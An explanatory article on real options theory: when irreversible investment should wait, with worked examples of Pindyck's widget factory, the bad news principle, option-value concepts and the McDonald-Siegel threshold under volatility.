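# When to stop waiting: optimal exercise timing in real options theory and the cost of delay

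## Acting now or later: the choice the theory studies

Real options theory, a branch of economics and finance, studies the timing of decisions that a person or firm cannot fully undo and need not make today. A mining company that owns a deposit can start digging this year or in ten years. A government can dam a valley now, or leave it alone and reconsider later. Each holds a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and at least partly irreversible action now or later. Economists call taking the action *exercise*, and exercise ends the right to wait. The word "real" distinguishes rights over mines, factories and land from traded financial options, whose theory supplied much of the mathematics.

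The theory's best-known result is that taking an action today can be a mistake even when the action is worth more than it costs. This conflicts with the standard method for judging investments, which starts from present value.

### Present value and the textbook rule

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. At a yearly return of 10 percent, $100 grows to $110 in a year, so a guaranteed payment of $110 a year from now has a *present value* of $100. A sum C that arrives in t years has a present value of C/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The present value of a stream of payments is the sum of the present values of each payment. If the stream pays C every year forever, starting a year from now, its present value is C/r.

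Suppose a landowner can build a small hydroelectric plant on her stream for $100,000. It will earn her $12,000 a year, indefinitely, starting a year after she builds. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those earnings have a present value of $120,000, called the *project value* (V). The *net present value* is the project value minus the cost, or $20,000. The textbook rule is to act whenever net present value is positive, so she should build.

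Before she follows the rule, she should ask how much of the $100,000 she could get back if she changed her mind. A *sunk cost* (I) is money one must pay to act and cannot recover afterwards. Hers is the full $100,000, since a concrete weir has no second use. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, traces most sunk costs to assets that only one industry or one firm can use. The owner of a steel plant can sell it to another steelmaker, but if demand for steel has collapsed, the buyer will offer little because the slump affects them too. Money spent on advertising cannot be recovered at all, because no other firm can use the advertising. Even cars and office computers, which almost any business could use, resell for well below their purchase price, partly because buyers suspect second-hand goods of hidden faults. Laws can also make an investment hard to recover, as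 when capital controls stop a foreign investor from selling their assets and taking the money out of the country.

Real options theory studies decisions to spend money that cannot be recovered afterward. The advice to ignore sunk costs applies once that money is spent. Before then, the decision-maker can still keep it, so the cost matters a great deal.

### Why a positive net present value is not enough

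The textbook rule compares building with never building, but the landowner could also build next year. The stream has room for only one plant, so she can build this year or next year, but not both. Building now is justified only if it is better than both building later and never building.

Suppose she knows that a cheaper turbine will bring the cost down to $85,000 next year. Building then will give her a net present value of $35,000 as of next year, which is worth about $31,800 today. Building now gives her $20,000. Both plans are better than doing nothing, so she has to compare them with each other, and waiting is worth more. If the cost were going to stay at $100,000, waiting would give her the same $20,000 a year later, worth about $18,200 today, so she should build now.

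When the outcome is uncertain, unlike in this example, there is another reason to wait, which is that whoever waits can choose after learning more. Most of the theory is about this reason. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, considers a forest that planners can clear for farming or preserve. They know what the farmland will yield but not what the forest is worth, because it may hold very valuable genetic information. They will find out if they wait one period. If the forest is valuable, preserving it yields 320 units of benefit over the two periods, while clearing it after the wait yields 140. If it is ordinary, preserving it yields 60, and clearing it after the wait still yields 140.

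Planners who commit today to preserving the forest for good will end up with 320 or 60, while those who wait will end up with 320 or 140, because they can still clear the forest if preservation turns out to be worth only 60. On the OECD's numbers, clearing the forest at once has a higher expected value than preserving it for good, so an analyst who compares only those two plans will choose to clear it. The analyst's calculations are correct, but they leave out waiting, which has a higher expected value than either plan.

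### The investment opportunity as a call option

Traders have long bought and sold rights of this kind. A *call option* on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, the *exercise price*, up to a date called the *expiry*. Luehrman (1998) points out in *Investment Opportunities as Real Options* that a company considering a project is in much the same position, because it can acquire the project's assets but doesn't have to. The terms match up as follows.

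| Call option on a share | Opportunity to invest | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the share | Project value: present value of the benefits of acting today | V |
| Exercise price | Sunk cost of acting | I |
| Expiry | Date on which the opportunity ends, such as the last day of a patent or mineral lease | T |
| Dividend rate that the option holder misses | Forgone-return rate: yearly return lost by holding the option instead of the project, as a share of project value | δ |
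| Value of the option | Option value: what the right to act is worth when its holder uses it at the best time | F |

Early exercise is the part of the comparison that matters for timing. Take a call option with an exercise price of $50 and six months to run, on a share trading at $58. The holder could exercise today and be $8 ahead. But if the share then fell to $40, she would own something worth $10 less than she paid for it, whereas a holder who had waited could let the option lapse and lose only what the option had cost her. If the share rose instead, the holder who had waited could still buy at $50. Because waiting limits the loss and preserves the chance of a gain, an option usually trades for more than the profit from exercising it immediately, and a holder who exercises early loses the difference. Dividends can make early exercise worthwhile, because they go to shareholders and not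 to option holders. For a real project, the counterpart of the dividend is the income that the finished project would already be earning.

Pindyck argues that a firm gives up its option when it invests, so the option's value is an opportunity cost of investing. The corrected rule is to act only when the project's value V is at least the investment cost I plus the option value F, or equivalently, when net present value is at least F. The landowner with the cheaper turbine on the way holds an option worth about $31,800, so her full cost of building today is about $131,800, which is more than the $120,000 she would get. The lowest project value at which acting is as good as waiting is the *exercise threshold* (V*).

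On the last day before expiry, the holder can no longer wait and exercises if V exceeds I, which is the textbook rule. The rule is therefore correct for a choice between now and never, but people misapply it when they use it for choices they could put off.

The match with share options is not perfect. A share option expires on a date fixed by contract, while an opportunity to invest can vanish without notice. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of an innovator whose unreleased product becomes worthless when somebody else brings out a cheaper or more sophisticated version. V is also usually an estimate, because no exchange quotes a price for a partly planned factory or an undeveloped valley.

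### Three conditions, and a canal through the Everglades

McDonald and Siegel open their paper with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would bring benefits over many years, but the government would have to pay for construction and the park would be lost as a place for recreation. McDonald and Siegel conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some definite margin, rather than whenever they are larger. Their reason is that building would damage the park's ecology beyond repair, while a government that waits can still build next year.

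Economists usually trace the value of waiting to three conditions: uncertain future returns, an investment that is at least partly irreversible, and some freedom over timing (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003, *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*). It is easiest to see what each condition contributes by removing it from the canal example.

Suppose engineers could fill in the canal, restore the wetland and recover all the money. The government could then build today, collect the benefits, and reverse the project if the park later seemed more valuable. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting has no value if the investor is certain to be able to recover the cost. In most real cases, the investor can recover only part of it.

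If construction were irreversible but planners knew every future benefit of the canal and every future visitor to the park, they could work out today the best date to build. That date might still be far off, as it was for the landowner who knew that turbines would get cheaper, but the planners would gain nothing by leaving the decision open, because no new information could change it.

The last of the three is freedom to delay. If the money for the canal lapses tonight, the choice is now or never, and the ordinary comparison of benefits with costs is correct. Firms do face such deadlines, and Pindyck mentions a patent or mineral lease about to expire and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. He thinks these cases are the exception and that firms can usually delay at some cost.

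The OECD's list has the same first two conditions, but its third is "waiting and learning". The addition of learning matters because a planner who is deeply uncertain about a wetland's value and completely free to postpone still gains nothing by waiting if she will know no more next year than she does now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reconciles the two versions by explaining that the right to postpone and the prospect of learning are valuable only together, since the decision-maker must expect to learn something and still be free to act on it.

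Waiting therefore brings both a gain and a loss. The *information gain* is how much one expects the choice to improve if one makes it after the next news. The *delay loss* is what one loses by carrying out the same choice later with no new information. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the rule for investment in nearly these terms, saying that one should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

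A government that puts off building the canal keeps all its options, but that is not true of every decision to wait. With global warming, the OECD notes, neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. Putting off action is therefore also partly irreversible, and the case for waiting cannot rest only on the fact that acting is irreversible.

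### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year on what he called the irreversibility effect, showed that planners who expect to learn more about a natural area have a reason to delay developing it that an expected-value calculation leaves out. In finance, the idea came from research on corporate debt. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, asked why firms do not borrow as much as they can, given that they can deduct interest from their taxes. He argued that much of a firm's market value consists of chances to invest later on good terms, and that heavy debt can lead the firm to pass those chances up. He treated them as call options on real assets, and the term "real options" appears in the abstract of the published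 article, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977). McDonald and Siegel, whose article appeared in its final form in 1986, derived an explicit formula for the value of the right to invest and for the best time to use it. In its simplest case, their problem was formally identical to one that Paul Samuelson and Henry McKean had already solved for share options that never expire. Pindyck published his survey in 1991, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) brought the research together in a book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. Fisher later compared the environmental model with Dixit and Pindyck's and found the two option values formally equivalent. The OECD, however, cites 2014 work by Christian Traeger that treats them as distinct quantities with a demonstrable relation.

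An AI assistant faces the same kind of choice when it is unsure which outcome a person wants. It can act now on its best guess or wait until it knows more. Acting now may rule out the outcome the person would have chosen, while waiting delays the help.

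## A factory that can be built this year or next

Pindyck uses a widget factory to show how much waiting can be worth. An investor can build the factory for $800, none of which she can get back. It makes one widget a year forever, starting at once, and costs nothing to run. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and then stay there forever. The risk-free interest rate is 10 percent. Pindyck assumes that investors can eliminate the price risk by holding many different assets, so they demand no extra return for bearing it and can discount the factory's income at the risk-free rate.

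If she builds now, she sells this year's widget for $100. The expected price from next year on is also $100, and $100 a year forever is worth $1,000 today. The project is therefore worth $1,100, and its net present value is $300.

If she waits a year, she will know the price before she pays. If the price is $150 a widget, the factory will be worth $1,650 next year: $150 for the widget it makes immediately and $1,500 for all the later ones. She will build it and gain $850. If the price is $50, the factory will be worth only $550, so she will keep her $800. An even chance of gaining $850 next year has an expected value of $425 then, or about $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though building now is profitable on average.

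The corrected rule gives the same answer, because the $800 cost plus the $386 option is $1,186, more than the project value of $1,100.

### When she should build at once

Building now is the better choice if the factory costs less than about $642. At a cost of I, building now is worth 1,100 − I, while waiting and building only after a rise is worth 0.5 × (1,650 − I)/1.1. Both are worth about $458 when I is $642. Below that cost, the income the investor would give up this year by waiting is worth more to her than being able to back out. If she follows the textbook rule, she builds at any cost up to $1,100, which is too early when the cost is between $642 and $1,100.

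Pindyck also varies the chance of a rise, with the cost back at $800. If that chance is q, building now is worth 1,000q − 200 and waiting is worth about 773q. Under the textbook rule, she should build if the chance of a rise is above 20 percent, but by Pindyck's calculation she should build only if it is above 88 percent. At 80 percent, building now has a net present value of $600, but waiting is worth $618.

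These switching points apply when the price changes once and then stays fixed. If the price keeps changing, the mathematics is more involved, but the decision still depends on comparing the value of acting now with the value of the right to act later.

### Why only the bad news counts

We can see where the $86 comes from by comparing the two plans at each price. The table gives present values, rounded to the nearest dollar.

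| Effect of waiting, compared with building now | If the price rises | If the price falls | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses this year's income | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Saves a year's interest on the outlay | +73 | 0 | +36 |
| Avoids paying for a factory that loses money | 0 | +300 | +150 |
| Total | −27 | +200 | +86 |

The $300 in the third row is the $800 cost minus $500, which is today's value of selling one widget a year for $50, starting next year. Compared with building at once, waiting leaves the investor $27 worse off if the price rises and $200 better off if it falls.

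The calculation does not include the good price of $150. If the price rises, an investor who built this year and one who waited will both own a factory and sell widgets at $150 from next year on. That income is the same under both plans, so it cancels when we compare them. The plans differ only in the first year's income, when the investor pays for the factory, and the loss if the price falls.

Bernanke formulated this result in 1983 as the *bad news principle*. As Maoz restates it in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (2004), an investor's willingness to invest now, given the current return, depends only on how severe the possible bad news is, not on how good the good news might be.

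Changing the prices illustrates this. Suppose the good price is $250 instead of $150. The net present value of building now rises from $300 to $800, but the value of waiting rises to $886, so she should still wait, by the same margin of $86. Now return the good price to $150 and raise the bad price from $50 to $70. Building now is worth $400 and waiting is still worth $386, so she should build. Raising the bad price by $20 changes her decision, although raising the good price by $100 did not. This is why Bernanke warned that present value is an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments. An investor may be right to defer a project with a very large present value and go ahead with one whose present value is barely positive.

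Maoz extends the principle to profits that can move up or down every period. In his model, building now is better than waiting for good news if the income the investor would collect before the good news arrives is worth more than the amount by which waiting reduces the present value of the cost. In Pindyck's factory, that income is worth $350, which is this year's $100 plus a 50% chance of the income stream worth $500 that follows a fall in price. Waiting for a rise reduces the present value of the cost from $800 to about $364, a saving of $436, so waiting is better by $86. At a cost of $642, the saving would equal the $350 of income, so that is Pindyck's switching point, regardless of how high the good price is.

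Maoz concludes that a regulation that reduces only very high profits makes a project less valuable but doesn't necessarily change the point at which a firm invests. If the government capped the widget price at $120, the factory's net present value would fall by half, to $150, but waiting would still be worth $86 more than building this year. A guaranteed minimum price of $70, however, would be enough to make the owner build this year.

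The principle applies only when the probabilities are fixed and the higher price is high enough to justify building. Raising the chance of a price rise does favor building now, because it makes the bad news less likely. And if the higher price were below about $73, an investor who had waited would not build at that price either, so its exact level would affect the decision to build now.

### Why hedging does not change the decision

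Since only the bad news matters, the investor might try to insure against it. Pindyck supposes that the investor can trade widget futures, contracts that set the price now for a widget delivered next year. The futures price is $100, equal to the expected price. She could build now and sell futures, so that she would gain on the contracts if the price of widgets fell.

Next year the factory will be worth $1,650 if the price rises and $550 if it falls, a difference of $1,100. She loses $50 on each widget sold in advance if the price rises and gains $50 if it falls, a difference of $100, so she has to sell 11 widgets to cancel the risk. (Pindyck's text has 5, which would offset less than half of the difference.) The factory and contracts together will then be worth $1,100 at either price, or $1,000 today. Adding this year's $100 and subtracting the $800 cost leaves her with a certain gain of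 $300, the same as she could expect without the hedge.

This is because the futures pay the same amount whether or not she has built a factory. If the price falls, they pay her $550, but she has still spent $800 on a factory worth $550. If she had sold the same futures without building, she would have the $550 and still have her $800.

An investor who waits can also hedge, by selling futures for 8.5 widgets. If the price rises, she builds and gains $850 but loses $425 on the contracts. If it falls, she doesn't build and gains $425 on the contracts. Either way she has $425 next year, worth $386 today. She is choosing between a certain $300 from building this year and a certain $386 from waiting, so she has no reason to build this year even if she hates risk. The same is true if she enjoys risk, because Bernanke's proof that worse possible news favors waiting also covers risk-lovers.

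Pindyck uses the same 8.5 widgets to value the opportunity the way traders value share options. In his example, the investor holds the right to build and also shorts 8.5 widgets, which means she borrows them, sells them, and must return them later. Her combined position has the same value next year at either price, so it must earn the safe rate of interest, which it does only if the right to build is worth $386 today. If nobody trades widgets, or anything whose price moves with them, she can't use this method, but she can still compare her plans directly as before.

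### Separating the gain from information from the loss from delay

To measure the delay loss and the information gain separately, suppose the investor commits today to building next year, whatever the price is then. Next year this plan would be worth $300 on average, or about $273 today.

Building now is worth $300. Committing to build next year regardless is worth about $27 less, because she gives up $100 of income and saves only about $73 of interest on the $800. This difference is the delay loss. If she waits and builds only after a rise, her plan is worth $386. The information gain is the roughly $114 by which this exceeds the value of building next year regardless. Subtracting the delay loss from the information gain gives the same $86, allowing for rounding.

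We can calculate the $114 directly from the mistake that the news lets her avoid. After a fall, committing to build would mean paying $800 for a factory worth $550, a loss of $250 next year, or about $227 today. The chance of a fall is one half, and half of $227 is about $114. Bernanke measures the gain from waiting the same way, multiplying the probability that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake by the expected size of the mistake. Delay costs $27 and avoids an expected loss of $114, so the investor should wait.

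The table above divides the same $86 differently. It counts the interest saving only after a rise, because an investor who is free to choose never pays the $800 after a fall. Here she pays it in both cases, so she saves more interest, and that extra saving reduces the loss that information lets her avoid.

A money-back guarantee would be worth as much to her as the information gain. If the builder promised to take the factory back next year for the full $800, she would use the promise only after a fall, when it would be worth $250. With the guarantee, building now would be worth about $414, more than the $386 from waiting. Real factories rarely come with such a promise, but being able to resell one for even part of its cost also makes building now more attractive. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) find in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that an option to disinvest generally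 raises the incentive to invest.

### Quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value

Environmental economists call the $114 the *quasi-option value* and usually credit the idea to Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Michael Hanemann. Fisher explains that the "quasi" distinguished it from another option value in the field, which can be negative and, unlike the quasi-option value, depends on people's aversion to risk. The quasi-option value is never negative because a planner can always ignore the news.

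Dixit and Pindyck's option value is instead the extra value of being free to choose the date, compared with having to choose between now and never. For the factory it is $86, because the best plan is worth $386 with that freedom and $300 without it. Two of these amounts have "option value" in their names, and many writers also use the phrase for the full $386.

| Measure | Comparison | Amount |
|---|---|---|
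| Net present value | Building now with never building | $300 |
| Option value (F), the value of the right to build | The best plan, when she may wait, with never building | $386 |
| Quasi-option value | Waiting with news to come, with waiting without it | $114 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | The best plan, when she may wait, with the best plan when she must build now or never | $86 |

The quasi-option value is calculated on the assumption that the investor will not build this year. Suppose she needs to buy a market report to learn next year's price before deciding. Without the report she would build now, which is worth $300. With it she would wait, which is worth $386, so the report is worth $86 to her. If a delayed permit has already ruled out building this year, her best choice without the report is to build next year whatever the price, which is worth $273. The report is then worth $114.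 Hanemann, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), distinguished this conditional value from the option value in Bernanke's work.

Fisher argued that the environmental and Dixit-Pindyck values are equivalent, using a proof in which first-period benefits drop out of the comparison. They do not drop out for the factory, because an investor who builds now receives $100 and pays $800 in that period, while one who waits does neither. Mensink and Requate (2005) rejected his claim in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They divided the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a value of postponement unrelated to uncertainty. For the factory, the quasi-option value is the information gain of $114, and the postponement value is −$27, which is the delay loss with its sign reversed.

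Fisher's equality holds in some cases. If the factory cost $1,100, a year's interest on the outlay would be worth the $100 of lost income, so delay would cost nothing and both values would be $250. The equality fails when postponing a good project is costly, which is when a planner most needs to know which value she is using.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) works out the decision rule for each value. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough to justify waiting, but a positive quasi-option value is not, because it leaves out what the planner loses by delaying. She has to add what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is what she could gain by acting later without learning anything. For the factory, that is $273. Added to the quasi-option value of $114, it makes $386, and she should build now only if the net present value is higher than that.

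Suppose a shortage lets the investor sell this year's widget for $200, while next year's price will still be either $150 or $50. Building now is worth $400 and waiting is still worth $386, so she should build. The Dixit-Pindyck value has fallen to zero, but the quasi-option value is still $114. If she waits because the quasi-option value is positive, she will lose $14. She will make the same mistake if she adds the $114 to the $386, which already includes it, and refuses to build unless the net present value reaches $500.

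Planners can also build too soon. If this year's price is $100 again, someone who compares the $300 net present value with the $114 quasi-option value will build at once, giving up the $86 that waiting would have added.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through Pindyck's factory example with every amount doubled and recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for practical work. It objects, among other things, that the quasi-option value stays the same however much the project would earn today. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the simpler guide to whether to act, but he sees a use for the quasi-option value in explaining the decision, provided that the planner reports the simple option value with it. From the $86 alone, she would know to wait, but not that a year's delay costs only $27 or that the news is worth $114.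 She needs both amounts to judge whether waiting would still make sense if the factory earned more this year or next year's news were less informative.

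## How far benefits must exceed costs before acting

Most prices keep moving, unlike the widget price, which settled after a year. McDonald and Siegel asked when an investor who can wait indefinitely should pay a sunk cost I for a project whose value V keeps changing. In the simplest case, she should wait until V reaches a fixed multiple of I, which can be about two for ordinary levels of risk.

The derivation normally uses stochastic calculus, but a coin toss is enough to show how it works.

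### A value that keeps moving

McDonald and Siegel assume that V follows *geometric Brownian motion*. Over any short period, the percentage change in V is the sum of steady growth at an expected yearly rate α and a random shock, unrelated to earlier shocks, whose typical size depends on the volatility σ. Independent shocks partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of time. At σ = 0.2, the typical shock is about 20 percent over a year, 10 percent over three months and 1 percent over a day.

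The investor always knows the project's current value, but its future value remains uncertain however long she waits. Pindyck contrasts this with Bernanke's model, in which news reduces uncertainty about an investment's future value.

If investors can diversify the risk away, as with the factory, they require only the risk-free rate r. The project's owner earns r as the sum of V's growth rate α and the forgone-return rate δ, so α = r − δ.

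### What the option must earn while the investor waits

The option pays nothing until its holder exercises it, so her only return is the rise in its value F. As long as waiting is best, the expected rise must equal r times F per year. If it were smaller, nobody would hold the option at that price, and if it were larger, buyers would bid the price up.

We can work out the expected rise by treating the random shock as a coin toss that moves V up or down by σV√Δt, with equal chances, over a short time Δt. The gain and loss would cancel if the graph of F against V were a straight line, but it curves upward because the holder can refuse a bad project. She therefore gains more from a rise in V than she loses from an equal fall. F′ is the slope of the graph, and F″ is the rate at which the slope increases. The average gain from the curvature is half of F″ times the square of the step, or ½σ²V²F″Δt.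 The general version of this result is *Itô's lemma*.

Growth in V adds (r − δ)VF′ per year. The two gains together must equal the required return:

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ = rF

### From the equation to the threshold

A good guess is that F is a constant times a power of V, or F = aV^β. Then VF′ equals βF and V²F″ equals β(β − 1)F. Every term contains F, which cancels:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

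This is a quadratic equation in β. Its left side equals −r when β is 0 and −δ when β is 1. Both are negative, so one solution is below 0 and the other is above 1. The general formula for F adds a multiple of each power. Three conditions determine the two multiples and the threshold V*:

1. F(0) = 0. If V ever fell to zero it would stay there, because any percentage of zero is zero, and the right to buy the project would be worthless. The negative power of V grows without limit as V approaches zero, so its multiple must be zero.
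2. F(V*) = V* − I. On exercising, the investor exchanges the option for the project and pays the cost, so the two sides must have equal value. Economists call this *value matching*.
3. F′(V*) = 1. At the threshold, the option's value must change by a dollar for each dollar change in V, just as the profit from exercising does. Economists call this *smooth pasting*, because the graph of F joins the line V − I without a kink.

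The third condition picks out the best threshold. Suppose a project costs $100, with r and δ both 0.04 and σ at 0.2, so that β is 2, and the investor plans to exercise at $150. Near that point, her option changes by only about 67 cents for each dollar change in V. If V is at $150 and she waits for it to move by a dollar, she will be a dollar better off if it rises and about 67 cents worse off if it falls, an average gain of about 17 cents. A one-dollar move takes about ten hours, and that delay costs her about a fifth of a cent. She should therefore wait beyond $150.

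Now suppose she plans to exercise at $300. Near $300 the option's value changes by $1.33 for each dollar change in V, so when V is $299 the option is worth $198.67. Exercising at $299 would bring her $199, so a $300 threshold makes her wait too long. With a threshold of $200, the option's value changes by exactly $1 for each dollar change in V near the threshold, and she can't gain by moving it either way.

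Combining the second and third conditions gives the McDonald-Siegel rule:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

Below the threshold, the option is worth (V* − I)(V/V*)^β. Because β is more than 1, V* is always more than I.

### Waiting for a project to be worth twice its cost

With r and δ at 0.04 and σ at 0.2, the formula gives β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The threshold is therefore 2I, or $200 for a project that costs $100, and the option is worth V²/400. When V is $100, building now has a net present value of zero, but the option is worth $25.

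We can check this against the required return. If V moves from $100 to $101 or $99, the option will be worth $25.5025 or $24.5025, which is on average a quarter of a cent more than its current $25. At this volatility, a 1 percent move takes about 22 hours, and a 4 percent annual return on $25 over 22 hours is also a quarter of a cent.

In their published article, McDonald and Siegel say that, for reasonable parameter values, it is optimal to wait until benefits are twice the cost. Their rule of thumb is that this threshold holds whenever benefits have no expected growth and the interest rate equals the square of the benefits' volatility. The multiple rises to 2.62 with no expected growth, a 2 percent interest rate and 20 percent volatility, their figure for the stock market.

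Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, derive the same threshold without smooth pasting, by treating the decision as a trade-off between a larger profit and an earlier one. An investor who waits until V reaches a chosen trigger earns the trigger value minus the cost, but at an unknown date. To value that profit today, she multiplies it by an expected discount factor, which is (V/trigger)^β for geometric Brownian motion. The table applies this to the $100 project when V is $100.

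| Trigger | Profit on investing | Expected discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $20 | 0.69 | $13.90 |
| $150 | $50 | 0.44 | $22.20 |
| $200 | $100 | 0.25 | $25.00 |
| $300 | $200 | 0.11 | $22.20 |
| $400 | $300 | 0.06 | $18.80 |

Dixit and colleagues compare this to a monopolist's choice of price, where a higher price brings more profit per sale but fewer sales. The formula for the best markup is the same, with β in place of the price elasticity of demand. The table also shows that moderate errors in choosing the trigger cost little in this case.

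An investor who waits for V to reach $200 may never build. Starting from $100, V must eventually either reach $200 or fall to almost nothing, because volatility lowers its typical path (a 20 percent fall followed by a 20 percent rise leaves V 4 percent lower). With no expected growth, V is like a fair bet whose average outcome is still $100, so the chance of reaching $200 must be one half.

That chance accounts for part of the 0.25 discount factor in the table. The rest is an average discount of one half in the cases where V does reach $200, which is the same as the discount for a fixed wait of about 17 years at 4 percent. Waiting is still best, because the option is worth $25 and building at once would earn nothing. McDonald and Siegel note that V may never reach the threshold if its expected growth rate is below σ²/2, which is 2 percent a year here.

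### Where the discount rate comes from

So far the investor has required only the risk-free rate. But many projects lose value in recessions, when other investments are doing badly, so investors want a higher return μ for holding them. Pindyck shows that option pricing can still give the threshold without an assumption about how much investors dislike risk.

Option pricing depends on *spanning*, the assumption that the market contains an asset whose price moves exactly with V, or that a trader could build and continually adjust a portfolio that does. The investor can then hedge the option as she hedged the right to build the factory, this time by shorting F′ units of the asset and paying its lender the income it yields at rate δ. The hedged position must again earn r, which gives the same equation as before, even though investors now require μ on the project. The required return and expected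 growth matter only through their difference, δ = μ − α.

Shackleton and Sødal (2005), in *Smooth pasting as rate of return equalization*, explain why investors can disagree about μ and still choose the same threshold. If an investor expects a 10 percent return on the $200 project and borrows the $100 cost at 4 percent, she expects to earn $20 a year and pay $4 in interest, which leaves $16 on a position worth $100. The option is also worth $100 at this threshold. It moves by 2 percent for each 1 percent move in V, so it carries twice the project's 6 percent risk premium, and its expected return is 4 percent plus 12 percent, or 16 percent. An investor who expected 8 percent on the project would calculate 12 percent for both. Smooth pasting makes the two returns equal at the threshold, whatever the investor's forecast.

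Pindyck thinks spanning holds for most commodities, which have spot and futures markets, and for manufactured goods to the extent that their prices move with traded shares. It may fail for a new product unlike anything on the market. The investor can then use *dynamic programming*, which means choosing the policy with the highest expected present value at a discount rate she chooses. The equation is the same, except that her discount rate replaces r.

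According to Pindyck, no theory gives the correct discount rate without restrictive assumptions about investors' or managers' attitudes to risk. The capital asset pricing model, the standard way of deriving a required return from how closely an investment moves with the market, does not apply without spanning. With no expected growth and σ at 0.2, the threshold is 2I at a discount rate of 4 percent and 1.5I at 12 percent. The threshold for a truly novel product therefore depends partly on a discount rate that the investor has to choose.

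### Does more uncertainty mean more waiting?

With r and δ still at 0.04, the threshold is about 1.4I at a volatility of 0.1, 2I at 0.2 and 2.8I at 0.3. At the same volatilities, the option on a break-even project is worth 0.13, 0.25 and 0.36 per unit of cost. Greater uncertainty therefore makes opportunities more valuable and firms slower to use them.

Pindyck uses this to explain how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen and seemed less predictable, and the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. The example fits the theory, but lower prices alone would have discouraged development. The high lease prices are better evidence, because lower oil prices should have made leases cheaper.

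These calculations hold δ fixed as volatility rises. McDonald and Siegel point out that if V tends to rise and fall with the market, greater volatility also raises the return investors require. With expected growth unchanged, δ must rise, which makes waiting more costly. They conclude that greater volatility can lower the option's value if the project's correlation with the market is high enough. If the project tends to do well when the market does badly, greater volatility lowers the required return and therefore δ, so the higher volatility and the lower δ both increase the option's value.

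The next table shows how large the reversal can be. It assumes that investors require an extra 0.4 percentage points of return for each percentage point of volatility that a project shares with the market. Each project starts with a volatility of 0.2 and a δ of 0.04, and its expected growth stays the same when volatility rises to 0.3.

| Volatility | Correlation with the market | δ | Threshold | Option value at break-even |
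|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Any | 0.040 | 2.00I | 0.25I |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.040 | 2.76I | 0.36I |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.068 | 1.95I | 0.24I |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.080 | 1.78I | 0.21I |

The two effects almost cancel at a correlation of 0.7. At a perfect correlation, the investor should act at a clearly lower value than before, even though the project has become riskier.

Wong (2006), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model*, proves that for any project with a positive correlation, the threshold first falls and then rises as volatility (σ) increases. The benefit of waiting depends on σ², which is tiny when σ is small, while the required return rises in proportion to σ. Wong's numerical example uses a risk-free rate of 10 percent, a correlation of 0.7 and the same price of risk as the table. If V grows by 5 percent a year, the threshold is 2I with no volatility, because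 growth alone justifies waiting. The threshold falls to about 1.47I at a volatility of 13 percent, then rises to 1.62I at 30 percent.

Investment can come later even when the threshold is lower, because volatility also slows the growth of a typical path. In Wong's example, a project is initially worth a tenth of its cost. The expected wait is about 60 years with no volatility, 57 years at a volatility of 5 percent and 90 years at 20 percent, even though the threshold at 20 percent is well below 2I. More volatility brings investment forward here only while volatility is below about 5 percent, a quarter of McDonald and Siegel's figure for the stock market. This range is wider for projects that start closer to the threshold, but it always ends at a volatility below the one that gives the lowest threshold.

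Other studies measure the effect by the chance that a firm invests within a set period. Sarkar (2000), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*, finds that more uncertainty can raise this chance, because larger swings can carry V up to the threshold within the period even when the threshold rises. Cappuccio and Moretto (2001) find that the direction of the effect depends on which market quantities adjust when the project becomes riskier. For instance, if the required return rises, either expected growth or δ must rise too. Higher growth with δ unchanged would leave Pindyck's result intact, while a higher δ works against it.

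Lund (2005), in *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?*, objects that greater volatility does not always increase the risk that investors cannot diversify away. A lawsuit against one firm, for example, makes its projects less predictable without tying them more closely to the market. The claim that uncertainty delays investment is therefore safest for risks that investors can diversify away. For risks that affect the whole economy, analysts must also consider how much the required return will rise.

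Greater variance can reduce an option's value even without risk aversion. McDonald and Siegel cite Brock, Rothschild and Stiglitz, who show this for projects that cannot recover once their value V falls to some minimum. If V is already close to that minimum, larger swings make permanent failure more likely.

### When a single threshold is the right rule

The fixed multiple of I comes from assuming that shocks are percentages of V. If shocks were the same size in dollars at every level of V, the investor should instead wait until V exceeds I by a fixed number of dollars. Dixit and colleagues find that a threshold still exists when V tends to return to a normal level, but calculating it requires an infinite series.

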